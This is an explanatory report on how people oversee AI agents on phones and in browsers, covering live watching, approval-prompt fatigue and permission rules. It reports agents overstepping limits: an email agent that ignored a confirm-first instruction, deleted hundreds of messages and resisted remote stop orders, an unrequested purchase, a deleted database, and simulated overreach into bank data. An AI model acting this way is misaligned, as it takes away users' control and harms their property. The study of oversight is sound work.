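Phone software is making it easier not to watch an agent work. *AOHP* (2026) describes an open-source phone system on which agents can run several slow or independent jobs in the background at once. A user watching one of these jobs isn't watching the others.

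### What people catch when they do watch

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* that even full attention has limits. They tested people on dark patterns, which are manipulative designs such as a pre-ticked box to share the user's data or an extra item that appears in a shopping cart. The researchers built websites with 16 dark patterns. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it on a desktop computer. They could pause the recordings, and skipped ahead if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

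People who supervised Operator avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Tang and colleagues conclude that oversight improves avoidance. But the comparison is with a person who had no agent, so some of the improvement may be Operator's doing. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator had run without supervision. It had avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Sorting the results by what Operator had done alone gives a different picture:

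| What Operator did when unsupervised | Tasks | Avoidance by people working alone | Avoidance by people supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the manipulation | 11 | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask the user | 5 | 33% | 54% |

These are simple averages of the per-task rates, and each rate comes from only about ten people. They suggest that supervision looked most successful when the agent made the right choice itself, leaving the supervisor little to catch. When the person had to decide, nearly half of the manipulations succeeded. Supervisors did worst on a site that forced people to register, where only 25% avoided the trap.

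Supervisors also looked at less of the page, following the item or tab the agent had chosen and ignoring everything around it. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. One participant, whose agent had clicked on a product, said, "I did not even see other ones". Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website later and realised that the bags might be too small.

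Participants said they had not noticed anything manipulative 66% of the time after supervising an agent and 59% of the time after working alone. That difference is small, and the comments are more convincing because they describe an error that watching can't correct. Someone who sees only the agent's path can notice a wrong click but not a better hotel further down the list.

The display made the agent harder to watch because it showed the written plan in one panel and the actions in another. Eight participants described switching back and forth, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly, and 13 said they had to guess why the agent had done something. Most of them stepped in at the first surprise, for example when the agent didn't scroll through the terms and conditions, and otherwise accepted what it did. Ending a task at the first surprise is cautious and works even for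 people who haven't recognised the trick, but it also ends tasks that were going well, which the avoidance rates don't account for.

Tunnelling should be worse on a phone, because the smaller screen shows less of the page. The participants also had nothing else to do. For both reasons, their results are best read as an upper estimate of what an ordinary person would catch through Gemini's live view, at least for subtle manipulation. A doubled quantity is easier to notice, and 70% of people working alone spotted and removed an extra item in the cart.

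### When users step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded what people do when they can take over from an agent at any point. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks in a web browser with an agent called CowPilot. Ten of the tasks were standard, such as finding a return flight within a budget, and participants chose the other ten themselves.

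People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves on the standard tasks, and 0.9 of 7.0 on their own tasks. The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, almost three times what those averages imply, so the true share may be higher. The standard tasks took nearly two minutes each, with the agent working for 93 seconds and the person for 24, so even these fairly active users spent most of the time waiting.

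Users stepped in to correct errors and to get the agent past menus it couldn't handle. Sometimes they took over before anything had gone wrong, because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo. They also stepped in when they realized they had a preference they hadn't stated. Someone who asks for toothpaste may not think to name a brand until they see the agent select the wrong one. A user who leaves the agent in the background doesn't see the brand until the toothpaste arrives.

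Participants differed in how they shared the work with the agent. Some hardly ever intervened. Others intervened rarely and late, but then finished the task themselves. A third group stepped in often and alternated with the agent, and a fourth made brief early corrections and then handed back control. The last style seems well suited to phones because an early correction prevents later steps from building on a mistake, but the user must be present at the start.

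The researchers then trained AI models on these recordings to predict when a user would step in. The trained models were 61% to 63% more accurate than the same models without this training, and users rated an agent that used the predictions 36.8% more useful. A phone agent could use a similar prediction to decide when to show its screen. But the models learned when people intervene, which isn't the same as when the agent is wrong. If users generally overlook a changed address, a model trained on their behaviour won't predict an intervention when the address changes.

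The largest body of evidence on real use comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the version studied asked for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, with a median length of about 45 seconds.

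Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift, with experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when needed. The company takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, but part of the increase may result simply from turning off approvals. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once they turn off approvals, they can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise even if users were paying no more attention than before.

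Only some interruptions meant that a user had caught an error. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% applied equally to experienced users, they would have corrected or redirected the agent in about 3% of turns. Judging whether that rate is high would require a count of the errors they missed.

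The people with 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users. The comparison covered only people who had signed up since late September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day by the time Anthropic published the figures in February. People who gave up after a bad experience never reached 750 sessions, so the rise in automatic approval may partly reflect which users stayed.

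Many users removed the approvals in other ways. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people didn't want the prompts. Still, the figures describe what users chose in their own work, which the laboratory studies can't do.

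Some of this should carry over to phones, because programmers, like phone users, give short jobs to an agent working in the background and find constant approval tiresome. But a programmer usually stays at the computer where the agent is working, can read its actions as text and gets quick feedback from tests, while a phone user may have put the phone in a pocket. Interruption rates on phones are therefore probably below 9%, unless phone agents get stuck more often.

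In Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. This is encouraging for users who aren't watching, because the agent's questions bring their attention back to the task, but they get no such prompt when the agent fails silently.

### The time limit on stopping an action

Noticing an error is useful only if there is still time to stop it. A wrong departure time becomes visible when the agent selects it and takes effect when the agent confirms the booking. Suppose the time between the two is w seconds, the user glances at the live view once every g seconds, and pressing stop takes r seconds after that. If glances fall at random and the user recognises the error at once, the chance of stopping it is about:

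(w − r) / g

This holds when w is longer than r and the result is below 1. If the wrong time is on screen for five seconds, and a user who glances every 30 seconds needs two seconds to react, the chance of catching it in time is 3/30, or 10%. Glancing twice as often would raise it to 20%. If the agent taps the confirmation within two seconds, the user can't stop it however closely they watch. The calculation is different for a handover, because the booking waits until the user acts.

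In real incidents, these intervals can be very short. In 60 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues classified, people could see the failure but had no meaningful opportunity to stop it. The AI was working largely on its own in 54 of those. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and all its backups in about nine seconds. In 42 incidents, an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed, and in 152, nobody noticed the error before it affected something else.

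Wang and colleagues stress that these numbers don't measure how common each problem is. The incidents come from two public databases of AI failures, one incident can fall into several categories, and errors that nobody notices go unreported. The incidents also range from chatbots to warehouse-scale software, and few involve ordinary phone errands.

One case is close to a phone errand, though. A journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for about $31. The agent overreached in a way a user could hardly have prepared for. People would leave a harmless request like a price lookup unwatched, so the time limit had probably run out before the journalist knew there was a purchase to stop.

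In February 2026, by contrast, a safety researcher at Meta saw an agent's error as it happened but couldn't stop it. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at the company's superintelligence lab, had been using OpenClaw, the agent from Pochampally and colleagues' study, to manage email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, and she had come to trust it on small tasks. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking.

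Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue's increasingly frantic instant messages ordering the agent to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, and she had to run to the Mac mini where it was working. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by the time she ended the process there.

An expert who works on this problem noticed the failure early and reacted at once, so neither complacency nor difficulty noticing rare events explains what happened. Her weeks of success with a test inbox were weak evidence of how the agent would handle her real one. The larger problem was that her safeguard and her order to stop were both messages to the agent. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against other requests, and that a real boundary must be one it can't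 cross.

OpenClaw ran on another machine, and Yue used her phone only to send it messages. Gemini's screen automation has a separate stop button on the device where the agent is working, which should avoid this failure. Agents that run in a data centre, such as Claude Duet and Muse, are closer to Yue's setup because the user again controls them remotely from a phone. Their users need a stop command that ends the work without the agent's cooperation, even on a poor connection.

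Some agents give users little control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed 30 agents of various kinds and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. The other ten may have had an undocumented stop button, but a user who has to search for it while an agent deletes email is unlikely to find it in time. Five of the 30 had a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. With five, users couldn't easily intervene or change direction between sending the request and getting the result.

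### How much watching to expect on a phone

None of these studies measured how often phone users open a live view, what they notice there or how quickly they react. An estimate for phones therefore has to combine measurements from other settings with guesses. Live watching prevents an error only if the user has the view open at the right moment, notices the error and stops it before it takes effect. The table gives a low and a high guess for the chance of each step, then multiplies the low guesses together and the high guesses together.

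| Condition | Closest evidence | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is watching at the right moment | People say they wouldn't watch in detail; experienced programmers interrupt a coding agent in 9% of turns | 5% | 25% |
| The user notices the error | In a flight simulation with other tasks, people caught about a third of failures by steady automation and four-fifths by changeable automation | 33% | 80% |
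| The user stops it in time | Incident reports show that people sometimes can't, but give no rate | 50% | 100% |
| Watching prevents the error | Product of the three guesses | about 1% | 20% |

Only the middle row uses measured detection rates, and those come from flight simulations of the early 1990s. The top row is the most uncertain, because interruptions show only that someone was watching at that moment, and many people watch without interrupting. The bottom row also assumes that the three conditions are independent, which is probably wrong, since a user who opens the live view out of worry will watch more closely and react faster.

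Even so, under the high guess, four out of five errors would get through. An agent that makes two mistakes in a thousand tasks would typically make both while its owner was doing something else. Google's advice to monitor tasks is reasonable for important ones, but as a general safeguard it relies on behaviour that people say they won't keep up and that would use up half the time the agent saves them.

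Watching only high-stakes tasks looks much better. A user who opened the live view only for ten flight bookings a year would spend about 15 minutes watching, at times when an error could cost $400. The share of expected loss this prevents is far larger than the share of errors it catches, but it doesn't help with surprises like the eggs.

For most errands, users will oversee the agent only when it prompts them to confirm an action or take over. They don't need to have been watching beforehand, and they have no time limit, because the action waits for their answer. These prompts give users their best chance of catching an error, if they read what they are approving.

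## When approval becomes a habit

A confirmation prompt protects users only if their answer depends on what the agent is about to do. Someone who taps "Allow" on every prompt is no better protected than if the prompts were switched off, and the phone still records their consent.

### A test for rubber-stamping

A long series of answers can show whether a user reads the prompts, which a single tap on "Allow" can't. A user is rubber-stamping if they deny wrong actions no more often than right ones.

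Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, turns this test into a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong actions denied) − z(share of right actions denied)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and −2.05 for 2%. A rubber-stamper has a d′ of 0, and d′ rises as a user gets better at telling wrong actions from right ones.

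The careful user in the earlier example denied 6 of 10 wrong actions (60%) and 20 of 990 right ones (2%), which gives a d′ of 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.3. Another user might deny 2% of both kinds, perhaps whenever a prompt arrives at a bad moment, and would have a d′ of 0. Their overall approval rates would be nearly the same, at 97.4% for the first user and 98% for the second.

How well users tell right actions from wrong ones is also separate from how readily they deny actions. A more suspicious user, who denies 90% of wrong actions and 15% of right ones, also has a d′ of 2.3. This user catches more errors than the careful user but blocks about 150 right actions in every 1,000, which is worthwhile only when errors are serious. Similarly, a user who starts denying fewer actions may just have become less cautious, not worse at spotting errors.

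The formula breaks down for a user who never denies anything, because z(0%) is infinite. A common fix is to add half a denial to each count and one action to each total, but this can mislead when wrong actions are scarce. With 10 wrong actions and 990 right ones, it gives a user who approved everything a d′ of 1.6. For a phone agent, it is safer to report the two percentages alongside d′.

### Reasons for a quick "yes"

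Rubber-stamping means approving a prompt without looking at it, whatever the reason. The user may be tired, may have stopped noticing the prompts, or may have decided that reading them isn't worth the time. A quick approval doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since a passenger may need only a second to see that "Heathrow, 6 a.m." is correct.

| Reason | When it gets stronger | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
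| Fatigue | After many decisions in one sitting | A rest, or fewer prompts |
| Habituation | After many prompts that look alike | A prompt that looks different |
| Deliberate delegation | When stakes are low or the agent has a good record | Higher stakes |

A user who deliberately approves every $5 food order without reading the prompt is rubber-stamping, but by the earlier inequality this is sensible. If the same user reads every prompt about a $400 ticket, their reliance is well calibrated. Researchers should therefore calculate d′ separately for cheap and expensive actions, because a combined figure would make this user look careless.

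The reasons for skipping prompts are harder to separate in real life. Someone might deliberately skip food-order prompts for a month and, in that time, stop noticing ticket prompts too, because both use the same card with the same blue button.

### What phone and browser warnings show

Android used to list an app's permissions on a screen just before installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 users and watched others install an app on their own phones. In both studies, about 17% looked at the permissions. Of the 24 observed users whose attention the researchers could classify, 10 knew about the list but didn't look at it, and 10 didn't know it existed.

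Three of the 10 who knew about the screen said they used to look at it but had stopped. This might be habituation, since about 90% of apps triggered the screen. But one participant said she had stopped worrying about location access because so many of her apps requested it, which sounds more like a change of mind.

Reading the screen didn't guarantee understanding it. Only 8 of 302 people answered all three questions about permissions correctly. One permission, shown under the large heading "Services that cost you money", let an app place phone calls. Nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card (32%) as knew that it allowed calls (35%).

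However, one in five people in the observed group could describe a specific occasion when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. An agent's confirmation should also be easier to judge than an obscure permission such as "Allow this app to read phone state and identity", because it concerns one action that the user has usually just requested. For example, most people can tell whether they meant to message Anna.

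Browser warnings have a better record. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used Firefox and Chrome data to study how people responded to about 25 million warnings during ordinary browsing. The table shows how often people continued to the site despite the warning.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
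| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the first two warnings, which were almost always correct. The third often appeared because a harmless site had a misconfigured security certificate, so many of the people who continued past it were probably right to. People seem to take a type of warning seriously when it is usually correct.

Chrome users ignored the identity warning twice as often as Firefox users, so the design of the warning may matter too. But the rates aren't entirely comparable, because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who avoided one suspicious site and visited another nine times would have ignored 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, which could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

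Two details suggest habituation. Chrome users who ignored an identity warning decided faster than those who heeded it. It took 1.5 seconds for 47% of the first group to click, and 3.5 seconds for 47% of the second. Users also ignored the most common type of identity error most often (82%) and fastest, while 57% continued past the rarest of the three main types. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, though people may also have learned that the common error was usually harmless.

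Making approval take more effort didn't seem to help. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. People also rarely opened hidden information, clicking "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings. If a phone agent's approval card puts the delivery address behind a "Details" link, hardly anyone will see it.

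### How fast attention fades

Brain scans show habituation by the second time people see a warning. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply at that second exposure and kept falling with further ones. They also tested polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown. People habituated to these substantially less, both in the scans and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

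*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern over a five-day working week, and the changing warnings kept their advantage throughout.

A drop in brain activity needn't lead to a bad decision, since people don't need to study a familiar picture as closely as a new one. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) provides more useful evidence for phones, from a three-week field experiment on app permission warnings. People heeded the standard warnings substantially less as the weeks passed. When the warnings changed their appearance, heeding declined much more slowly, and most of the benefit remained after three weeks. According to the university's press release, *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), small changes in appearance led people to heed warnings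 20 percent more of the time.

This is encouraging, but people can heed more warnings without d′ rising. An unfamiliar-looking prompt might make users deny more requests of every kind, including correct orders. To rule this out, researchers would also have to measure how often people refuse harmless requests.

An agent's approval card also differs from a warning that repeats the same message, because the recipient, date and price change every time, even though the frame stays the same. A user who has stopped looking at the card will miss the one line that matters. Changing the frame's colour might draw their attention back to the card, but emphasising that line would probably work better, especially when it contains something unusual, such as an address the user has never ordered to before.

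### Why programmers approve

Most evidence about how people approve AI agents' actions comes from programmers. Coding agents typically ask before they run a command, edit a file or connect to the internet, and a long session can include hundreds of these requests.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they respond to permission requests, then surveyed more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true shares of skimmers and default approvers may be higher.

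All the reasons in the earlier table came up in the interviews. One person found reading and approving each request exhausting. Another worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Others delegated deliberately, paying less attention because their agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could do little damage. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline said they wouldn't read anything.

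Their attention wasn't uniformly low, however. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they really do this, they are behaving as calibrated users should, but the extra scrutiny works less well for errors that look routine. For example, a request to message the wrong Anna appears on the same card as a request to message the right one, at the moment the user expects it.

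Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. An approval rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, though people often quote one as proof. If an agent got 1 action in 500 wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. Users may also refuse correct actions because they want the job done another way. Without knowing which actions were wrong, nobody can calculate d′ from the 93%.

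The same problem affects *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which compared people's earlier and later reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments and the approval rate for human-written code fell. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this better than well-founded trust does. They may be right, but they would need to show that reviewers let through more bad code. Reviewers also still turned down more than 60% of the agents' submissions, so they weren't approving out of habit alone.

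Carefully checking an agent's work doesn't seem to make people more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among everyone else. A phone user who always inspects the finished shopping cart may likewise approve a prompt to share their location without reviewing it closely.

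Knowing about the risks didn't help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users probably hear about more problems and approve more, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowledge probably doesn't make people careless, but the result gives little reason to hope that Google's written warnings will keep users reading prompts.

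Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without reading them. These developers may simply be more careful, but a diff also gives a reviewer something specific to look at, which many permission prompts don't.

### Prompts that leave users guessing

Even an attentive user can't catch an error that the approval prompt doesn't show. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products, 15 of which ask for approval while the agent works. Based on their reading of the products rather than a count of prompts, they judge that most of these prompts show only a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. More informative displays, such as a preview of the changes or a summary of the plan, tend to accompany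 less common kinds of approval.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports about coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt was uninformative, and some involved both.

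In one of their examples, an agent asks to run an ordinary command that builds a program. The command also runs a script, hidden in a component the program depends on, that steals the user's login key. The prompt shows only the command. A user would deny it only by luck or by denying everything, so d′ would be close to 0 however carefully the user read.

In the 80 cases of automatic approval, by contrast, many users had switched to "YOLO mode", which skips prompts, so they had no prompts to ignore. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, saying that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Fatigue can therefore lead users to deliberately delegate approval to the agent. The reports can't show whether this choice was bad on average, because nobody files a report when an unchecked agent does its job or when a prompt prevents a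 disaster.

These studies probably overstate how much fatigue phone users feel and understate how well they can judge a request. Ordering dinner may take one or two confirmations rather than hundreds, and a card that names the restaurant and the total is much clearer than a line of code. Claude Duet's detailed approval card avoids the worst of the problem. But a phone prompt can still leave out the detail that is wrong. A passenger could see nothing wrong with "Confirm ride to airport, $38" even if the agent had set the pickup for 6 p.m. instead of 6 a.m.

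Habituation should carry over better than fatigue because it depends on repetition and can begin with the second exposure. Phone users have also spent years dismissing requests about cookies, notifications and updates. If an agent's approval card looks like those requests, some users may already be habituated to it the first time they see it.

### One wrong action in 500 prompts

A heavy user might get 20 prompts a day from an agent that proposes a wrong action once in 500 prompts. That user would see a wrong action about once every 25 days. At ten seconds per prompt, they would read for about 83 minutes for each wrong action that comes up, which explains why many people would rather not read the prompts.

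Users who learn from experience will also deny fewer and fewer actions, even if they are good at spotting errors. Over 500 prompts, the careful user with a d′ of 2.3 denies an average of about 10 right actions and 0.6 wrong ones, so only about 1 denial in 18 stops an error. The other 17 delay something the user wanted, and the user may have to explain the request to the agent again.

Up to a point, they should. Let C be the cost of mistakenly stopping a right action and L the loss from letting a wrong one through. If 499 actions in 500 are right, a user who has read the prompt should deny it only when what they see is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong action than from a right one:

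499 × C / L

With C at $1, the figure is about 100 for a $5 food order and 1.25 for a $400 flight ticket. A vague feeling that something is off is therefore no reason to stop the food order, but it is a good reason to stop the flight booking and look again, so a user who habitually responds to both prompts the same way will get one of them wrong.

### Why laboratory results may flatter users

To show each participant ten wrong actions at a realistic error rate, an experimenter would need 5,000 prompts per person, which would take nearly 14 hours to read at ten seconds each. Researchers therefore use far more errors than an ordinary user would meet. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* met faulty code in most of their tasks, and participants in the 113-person comparison of permission designs in the next section supervised a simulated day of agent actions.

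This probably makes participants look more vigilant than they would be at home. The experiments with X-ray-like images showed that people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. Participants who see an error early will expect more errors. An hour in a laboratory is also too short to show the decline that Vance and colleagues measured over three weeks, and participants usually have nothing else to do.

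Research on browser warnings points the other way, though, and suggests that people take less care when they have nothing to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe laboratory studies in which 55% to 80% of people ignored Firefox's identity warnings, compared with 33% in their own field data for a slightly newer version. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another, 36% of people who logged in with their own bank password ignored the warning, compared with 53% of all participants.

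Both biases could affect a study of phone agents, making users look too alert if errors are too frequent and too careless if the money is invented. Overly frequent errors are probably the larger problem for routine confirmations. A browser warning is itself a sign that something may be wrong, so people can heed it without examining the site. An agent's confirmation appears before right and wrong actions alike, so the user has to find the error in the text, and rare errors are easiest to miss in that kind of search.

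A phone maker could settle the question with a field test. With users' permission, it could occasionally show a card for a wrong action that the phone would discard even if the user approved it. The company could learn a lot about one person from five such cards. Someone who catches 60% of errors would deny at least two of the five 91% of the time, while someone who denies 2% of all actions, right or wrong, would do so less than 1% of the time.

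But planted errors also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. A person who gets 20 prompts a week would normally see about two wrong actions a year, and five planted ones would more than triple that. The company could avoid most of this effect by showing each user only one planted error and pooling the responses of thousands of people. It would then know how often its users catch a wrong payment or a misdirected message, but not which users had stopped reading the prompts.

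## Approving each action, automatic screening and rules set in advance

Designers can try to keep users reading prompts by showing them fewer. A second AI model can screen the agent's actions and send only the doubtful ones to the user for approval. Alternatively, users can write standing rules that set in advance whether the agent may take a kind of action without asking, must ask first, or may never take it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared both designs with having users approve every action.

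### One simulated day, three designs

Yan analysed the decisions of 113 US adults from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, from morning email through an airport trip to evening travel plans. Eleven of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride and telling a roommate about it, were needed for the day's stated goals. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by trying to call the airport, buy travel insurance, buy a lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, and announce publicly that the user was travelling.

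Each participant worked with one of three designs:

- **Per-action approval:** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic screening:** a model had judged each action beforehand. Eight ran without a prompt, and 44 people decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules:** 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and always ran.

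| | Per-action approval | Automatic screening | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, rules set in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automatic screening. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People felt about equally in control under all three designs, so they apparently didn't notice that the rules protected them less.

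The screening model sent every overreach action to the user, so the user had approved each one that went through. A real screener would also miss some. If it caught 90% of overreach actions and users responded in the same way, the share blocked would fall from 53.9% to 48.5%.

The people who reviewed every action individually distinguished overreach from required actions, denying 59.6% of the former and only 5.9% of the latter. Their d′, which measures how well people tell wrong actions from right ones, was about 1.8. The screening group's d′ was about 1.3 on the prompts it saw, but its only prompts for required actions concerned a payment and two deletions, which people are probably more willing to refuse than a calendar entry.

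Approval rates varied widely between overreach actions. In the per-action group, 88% allowed the unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, while 21% allowed the public post about travelling. About a third of the group approved each of the other five. Excluding the airport call, the group blocked 68% of overreach actions, and its d′ rises to about 2.0.

Approving the call wasn't necessarily a mistake, either, since it cost nothing and many travellers might be glad of it. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the user would welcome it. The blocking rate therefore understates how often people got what they wanted, although they may also have approved things they would later regret.

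### Why people's own rules blocked less

Participants mostly used the standing rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 (67%) of them. The "allow" rules let through only 15 more.

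This approval rate covers only actions that people had chosen to be asked about, so it isn't directly comparable with the 40% in the per-action group. For example, people who felt strongly about privacy may have chosen "never" and so received no prompts about it. But this selection can't explain the overall result. In the standing-rules group, 148 of 245 overreach actions went through, compared with about 99 if the group had approved overreach as often as the per-action group did.

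Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons. Perhaps having written rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Before the task, Yan had asked participants how the assistant should handle certain examples. They had answered "never" to examples matching 56 of the overreach actions that later appeared as prompts, yet they approved 24 of the 56.

They were also reluctant to turn a clear preference into a rule. In 22 cases, someone gave the same answer, "allow" or "never", to both examples in a category, but in only 11 of those cases did they set the matching rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known this, and "ask" was a reasonable choice given what they knew.

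Firmer rules would have blocked required actions as well as overreach in the other three categories, because each contained both. Someone who chose "never" for everything would have blocked all seven overreach actions and 6 of the 11 required ones. A spending limit wouldn't have solved this. The unrequested insurance cost $12 and the lounge pass $25, while the ride the user wanted cost $35, so a $30 limit would have stopped the ride and allowed both extras. Whether an action is overreach depends on what the user asked for, but a rule about a kind of action applies regardless of the request.

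More specific rules may help with some actions. Yan suggests that after the user approves several messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which the user can type a request such as "grant access to calendar for July", then review and edit the permission that a language model drafts from it. But specific rules can overlap. If two permissions cover the same calendar entries, removing one doesn't necessarily end the agent's access, and the user has to spot the other.

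Standing rules saved some effort. Judging by the recorded times, people spent about 31 seconds writing their rules and 98 seconds answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for the group that approved everything. The total saving wasn't statistically reliable over a single day, but it should grow with use because people would write their rules only once. Whether the time saved justifies about 1.4 more overreach actions per person per day depends on what those actions are.

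The percentages would probably differ on a real phone, where the agent would overreach in far fewer than 39% of its actions and people would have their own money and files at stake. The differences between groups should be more dependable than the rates themselves, because all three groups worked under the same conditions. But the designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show that writing the rules caused the extra approvals.

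Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone. Among the 94 people from the original random sample, the standing-rules group blocked 25 points less than the per-action group, so the later recruitment doesn't explain the gap. No ethics board reviewed the study, because Yan had no access to one. Participants gave informed consent, and the simulation touched no real accounts.

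### Asking about fewer actions

A phone maker could decide for its users which steps need a prompt. One option is to ask only before steps that are hard to undo or that affect other people, such as payments, messages and permanent deletions. Another is to stop only at payment and hand control to the user, as Gemini is supposed to do. Yan didn't test either, but the 18 actions show roughly what each would catch. The last column of the table assumes that people deny each overreach action as often as the per-action group did.

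| When the agent stops | Overreach actions the user sees | Required actions the user sees | Overreach blocked per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 7 of 7 | 11 of 11 | 4.2 |
| When the screening model has doubts | 7 of 7 | 3 of 11 | 4.2 |
| Before spending, sending, calling or deleting | 5 of 7 | 6 of 11 | 2.9 |
| At payment only | 2 of 7 | 1 of 11 | 1.3 |

The screening group actually blocked 3.8. Asking before consequential steps would produce 11 prompts, one more than screening did, and would still not catch the agent reading bank transactions and private messages. Handing payments over to the user would interrupt people only three times but would miss five of the seven overreach actions. Because this protects only money, a phone agent that can also post, delete and read messages needs other safeguards.

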